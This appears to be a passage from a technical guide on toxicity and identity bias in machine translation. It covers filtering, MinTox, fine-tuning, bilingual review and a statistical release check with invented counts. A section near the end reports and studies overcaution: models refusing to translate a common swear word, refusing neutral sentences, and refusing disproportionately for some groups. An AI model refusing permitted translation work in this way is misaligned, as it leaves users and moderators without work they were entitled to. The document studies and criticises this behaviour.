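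For languages with little training data, a developer can supply whole example translations instead of single terms. Alastruey and colleagues had their model look up existing translations that shared words with the new sentence and put them in the prompt. Across 20 difficult languages, this raised the average quality score (chrF++, out of 100) from 29.9 to 36.2 for translation into English and from 24.1 to 26.8 out of English. The collections they searched held between 11,000 and 300,000 examples per language. They did not measure attitude, but they did reduce poor handling of rare words, which is a likely cause of harsher wording.

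### Cleaning the training pairs

If the system has learned an insult from bad training pairs, the developer has to remove those pairs and retrain, because a glossary does not remove the insult from the system. The strict filter in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, which dropped every pair with unequal numbers of toxic words, removed 89% of the toxic words from the output with little loss of quality. The chrF score changed by half a point or less in seven of the eight languages or scripts, and rose sharply in French.

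A more cautious filter, used for NLLB-200, achieved much less. It dropped a sentence pair only if the two sides differed by several toxic words, because single-word matches were often false alarms. Among English comments, 63% of those with at least one listed word were actually toxic, compared with 88% of those with two or more.

*No Language Left Behind* reports a test of this filter, combined with other quality filters, on small systems for ten language directions. The total number of toxic words in their output fell only from 208 to 197. For English to Twi, which had the most, it fell from 138 to 136, and for English to Venetian it rose from 14 to 22. Quality stayed the same or improved in all ten directions, even though the filters removed between 21% and 59% of the training pairs. The strict filter therefore seems the better choice when a developer can accept losing some good pairs.

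Removing all toxic text from the training data would be a mistake, because a system trained without insults cannot translate them correctly. This is why the NLLB developers kept sentence pairs with toxic words on both sides. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) similarly found that language models trained on text without toxic passages produced less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it.

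Filters make mistakes about minority groups in particular. Dan and colleagues warn that filters can misjudge dialect and reclaimed slurs (insults a group has adopted for itself). A filter that discards friendly sentences containing "queer" leaves the system with fewer examples of the word, which could make its translations of it worse.

Cleaning the pairs might also reduce the opposite error, in which a system tones down insults. When the NLLB developers read a sample of one-sided pairs, most were mismatched, but in some the translator had toned down the insult. A system trained on such pairs can learn to do the same. The strict filter removes these pairs because it applies whichever side has the extra toxic word, but neither study measured whether the retrained systems toned down insults less often.

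This repair requires the training data, a new training run and a reliable word list for each language. The shortest of the NLLB lists has only 36 entries. Someone who only uses a commercial system cannot apply the repair.

### Blocking insults during translation

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and block insults during translation. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called MinTox. The system translates the sentence as usual, and a program searches the output for listed words. If it finds one, it searches the source as well. If the source contains none, the system translates the sentence again and discards every partial translation that contains the offending word.

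With the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, MinTox reduced the share of HolisticBias translations with a listed word from 0.407% to 0.030%, averaged over 144 languages. An earlier method, ReSeTOX, reduced it only to 0.232% in the same test. García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023), in *ReSeTOX*, adjust the model's internal values when a detector finds an insult, so as to minimise

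α × toxicity of the next word + (1 − α) × departure from the model's original prediction

where α is a number between 0 and 1. A high α removes more insults but lets the translation drift further from the source. MinTox is simpler and needs less computation, because it only bans a word and searches again.

The figure of 0.030% flatters MinTox, since the same word lists decided what to block and what to count. A manual check of speech translated into text by Meta's SeamlessM4T gives a fairer picture. Native speakers read the translations in which the lists had found a toxic word, before and after the repair:

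| Target language | Toxic before MinTox | Still toxic, on the list | Still toxic, missed by the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 231 | 21 | 1 |
| Spanish | 826 | 59 | 17 |

MinTox removed about nine in ten of the insults in both languages. Of the 21 that remained, 18 were the same Catalan word for filth. MinTox had banned only one of the ways to assemble that word from word pieces.

Removing an insult does not guarantee a correct translation. SeamlessM4T translated "stocky girl" into Spanish as "stupid girl", but correctly used "robust" when MinTox was applied. It also translated "hearing-impaired girl" into an obscene Catalan phrase, and blocking the obscenity produced nonsense containing the word "herring". In a Russian example, NLLB-200 kept the insult in a grammatical form that was missing from the filter's word list. After adding a filter, a tester should therefore check the output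 with a different detector or with human readers.

Banning the whole list instead of only the word found roughly halved what remained on HolisticBias, from 0.031% to 0.014%. But it takes more computation, and it lowered the BLEU score on ordinary sentences translated out of English from 24.9 to 23.9.

MinTox needs no retraining and slows translation only for flagged sentences. Using it requires control over how the system generates text, which app users do not have. It can serve languages that have a usable word list. It works less well for spoken output, where it controls only the text that the system later turns into speech. In speech output, it removed between a quarter and a half of the added toxicity on HolisticBias.

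*Seamless* (2023), which describes a later Meta system for translating speech and text, combines MinTox with filtered training pairs. MinTox does not change a translation if the source already contains a toxic word, so it would not stop the system from adding a second insult to a rude sentence.

None of this helps when the system translates "shrewd" with the Chinese word for "sly". If a developer banned that word, the system could no longer translate a sentence about someone who really is sly.

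### Fine-tuning on balanced examples

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, is the natural way to correct a learned association. The developer would write sentences that use each attitude word equally often for each group, and translate the word the same way every time. If "gruff" becomes "hoarse" for a man, it would also become "hoarse" for a transgender person in the matching example.

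No published study appears to have tested this on attitude words in translation, so its effect is unknown. Experiments by Alastruey and colleagues show one risk. They fine-tuned their model on examples in 25 languages, mixed with an equal amount of general training data. For five of these languages with a moderate amount of data, translation out of English improved from 43.0 to 47.5 on chrF++, but translation into English fell from 48.4 to 42.7. They suspect the model deteriorated because the same English sentences appeared many times, paired with different languages.

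Balanced examples are repetitive because the matching sentences differ only in the identity term. A developer should use many different sentences with few versions of each, and check general translation quality in both directions afterwards.

The set also needs hostile sentences with equally hostile translations. Otherwise the model may learn to use kind words when translating any sentence about a gay man. The attitude words in the training examples must not appear in the later test.

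The method could work for any language with enough translators, but it requires more than a glossary does. Translators have to write and check the examples, and the developer needs either access to the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning.

### Letting bilingual speakers choose the wording

Speakers from the groups concerned can choose both the glossary terms and whole example translations for the prompt. Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure for this in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*. Singlish is a Singaporean mixture of English, Malay, Hokkien and other languages. The researchers wanted to translate online Singlish comments into Chinese, Malay and Tamil while keeping any insults.

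Three language models each translated 20 sentences, some harmful and some harmless. In the first round, bilingual volunteers marked every acceptable translation or wrote their own. In the second they narrowed the choice, and in the third they voted for the best. The volunteers' own versions won for 11 of the 20 sentences in Chinese and Tamil and for 18 in Malay, often because their spelling was more colloquial. GPT-4o mini then translated new sentences with the most similar of these examples in its prompt.

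Other speakers rated 200 of the new translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone. The averages were 3.83 in Chinese, 4.09 in Malay and 2.49 in Tamil, while the volunteers' chosen examples averaged 4.07, 4.08 and 3.30. Without ratings for translations from a plain prompt, it is unclear how much the examples helped. The Tamil result is also uncertain because only two people rated each of Malay and Tamil, and they tended to give low scores.

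The reviewers, who came from public-sector organisations, introduced their own bias. Ge and colleagues found that the reviewers' sensitivity to harmful content made them stricter about what they would write. They may also have missed some online slang. For the final ratings, the researchers switched to university students, who were more comfortable with such language.

A developer who asks members of a minority to review translations should ask them which term they would accept in a neutral sentence, and whether the translation of a hostile sentence is as hostile as the original. Reviewers who are asked only to remove offensive wording will remove some that accurately translates the original.

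Reviewing 20 sentences takes little time, and the method works for languages with no word list or detector. It requires several willing speakers, and finding them may be the hardest part in small communities or where being openly gay is dangerous.

### When a hostile text comes out mild

A system tuned to be inoffensive can fail in the opposite direction, by softening a hostile source or refusing to translate it. The recipient of a threat then doesn't know they were threatened, a moderator leaves an abusive post online, or a court reads a milder message than the defendant sent. Readers are as unlikely to notice softening as a negative shift.

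Ge and colleagues observed this in their Tamil translations, which raters often found sanitised or emotionally flat even when the meaning was correct. Insults were weaker, and polite words replaced slang. The researchers partly attribute this to Tamil's lack of direct equivalents for Singlish slang, so safety training may not be the only cause.

Refusals are easier to see. *Safety Tax* (2025), a study of how safety training affects reasoning models, gives an example of a model that declined to translate a common English swear word into Spanish and offered to suggest more respectful expressions. That leaves a subtitler or language learner without an answer to an ordinary question.

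Even neutral text can trigger a refusal. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 translations of a standard test set (0.55%) and Google's PaLM 2 for 23 (0.12%). The researchers read all of these cases and linked them to subjects such as racial stereotypes, drugs and explosives. Refusals also depended on the target language. A sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish but triggered the safety filter in Czech, so a tester has to check refusals in every target language.

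Toxic text is harder to handle because a model may refuse to translate it. *Translate, then Detect* tested a fix by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, which had refused to translate some of the online comments, on ordinary translation examples. This lowered the refusal rate in all 17 languages. People checked a sample of the original model's apparent refusals in five languages, and the fine-tuned model had translated all the comments in that sample.

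The fine-tuned model's translations also made it easier for a classifier to find toxic comments in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plentiful training text, but harder in some languages with little. The check showed that the model had stopped refusing, but it did not compare how hostile the comments and their translations were, so the model may still soften some comments.

The same check showed that automatic counts of refusals can be unreliable. People confirmed all the refusals that the program had flagged in German and Thai, but only 40% of those in Levantine Arabic.

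Refusals may also affect some groups more than others. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the toxicity, which is a different task from translation. The models refused or added moral advice in about 3% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. To compare groups, the researchers calculated

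bias ratio = group's share of the refusals / group's share of all the texts

A ratio above 1 means that the models refused texts about the group disproportionately often. The average was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, above 1 for sexual orientation, and 0.81 for gender and sex. If translation systems behave the same way, a moderator would lose a larger share of the evidence of abuse against Palestinians or Muslims than of abuse against women.

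A translation should keep the attitude of the source, whether friendly or hateful. If the source can be read either way, the system should choose the meaning that fits the context, and it should make the same choice whichever identity the sentence mentions. García Gilabert and colleagues likewise count both added and deleted toxicity as serious mistakes, though they expect added toxicity to damage users' trust more.

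Testers should count harsher and milder translations separately, because the two can cancel out in an average.

Equal scores for two groups are not enough to meet this standard. With the glossary, Llama 2's translated attitude words were slightly positive on average for both groups. Many of them may have been more positive than the English originals, because the range Chen and colleagues used to select the English words leans negative. Readers cannot tell from the published scores whether the wording was faithful.

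### A release check from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to release a system that translates from English into Spanish. All the counts in this example are invented.

The developer first chooses the minority groups and pairs each with a comparison group, such as gay men with straight men, trans women with cis women, and disabled people with non-disabled people. Spanish speakers from the minority groups choose the terms. The developer decides in advance that a gap of three percentage points is too large.

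The next step is to build the pairs. The number needed depends on how often the two sentences in a pair get different results. Suppose the wording turns harsher in 9% of the sentences about gay men and 6% of those about straight men, including 4% of pairs in which both turn harsher. Only the sentence about the gay man then turns harsher in 5% of pairs, and only the one about the straight man in 2%. If D is the share of pairs with different results (0.07) and d is the gap (0.03), then

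pairs needed = 7.84 × (D − d²) / d² = 7.84 × (0.07 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 600

The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a 95% confidence interval. Without pairing, the developer would need about 1,200 sentences for each group. If the two sentences got different results in 15% of pairs instead of 7%, the test would need about 1,300 pairs.

The formula assumes that every pair is independent, but sentences that share an attitude word tend to get similar results. With five sentences per word and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the developer has to multiply the formula's result by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.4. This gives about 850 pairs, built from 170 attitude words. The developer builds two such sets with no attitude words in common and puts one aside. AmbGIMT's 384 ambiguous words would be enough for both. The developer also adds 200 openly hostile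 sentences about each group to each set.

The developer then translates the first set with the prompt and settings that users will get, keeps every refusal and empty output, and runs two attitude tests. In the first, Spanish speakers who cannot see the identity rate each describing word against its English source. In the second, the developer searches both the source and the translation for slurs and insults, to find any that the system added or dropped.

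To compare the groups, the developer calculates a 95% confidence interval from the n pairs:

gap ± 1.96 × √(1.4 × (D − d²) / n)

For gay men and straight men, the ratings of the describing words give these results:

| Result (invented) | First set | Unseen set, after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sentence about the gay man turned harsher | 59 | 30 |
| Only the sentence about the straight man turned harsher | 25 | 26 |
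| Same result for both | 766 | 794 |
| Gap (points) | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 6.5 | −1.6 to 2.5 |

In the first set, the entire interval is above zero, so the system is harsher about gay men. With three groups to compare, a fair system would have about a 14% chance of showing a gap for at least one of them, which is another reason to repeat the test.

The developer now reads the worst cases, starting with the 59 sentences and any added slurs. In more than half of these cases, the system has dropped or mistranslated the identity term. This suggests trying a glossary first, rather than fine-tuning or searching the training data.

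After adding the glossary, the developer translates the unseen set. The interval for the gap now lies entirely below the developer's limit of three points, so the system passes this part of the check. An interval that includes zero can still extend past the limit and fail. With only 100 pairs and the same rates, the interval would run from about −5.5 to 6.4, which includes a gap twice the limit.

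After the repair, the system softens or refuses 24 of the 200 hostile sentences about gay men, up from 8, while the figure for the 200 about straight men stays at 9. Reading the 24 shows that the system has started replacing slurs with the glossary's neutral term. To fix this, the developer limits the glossary to sentences that use the neutral English term, then repeats both tests on sentences that the system has not yet translated.
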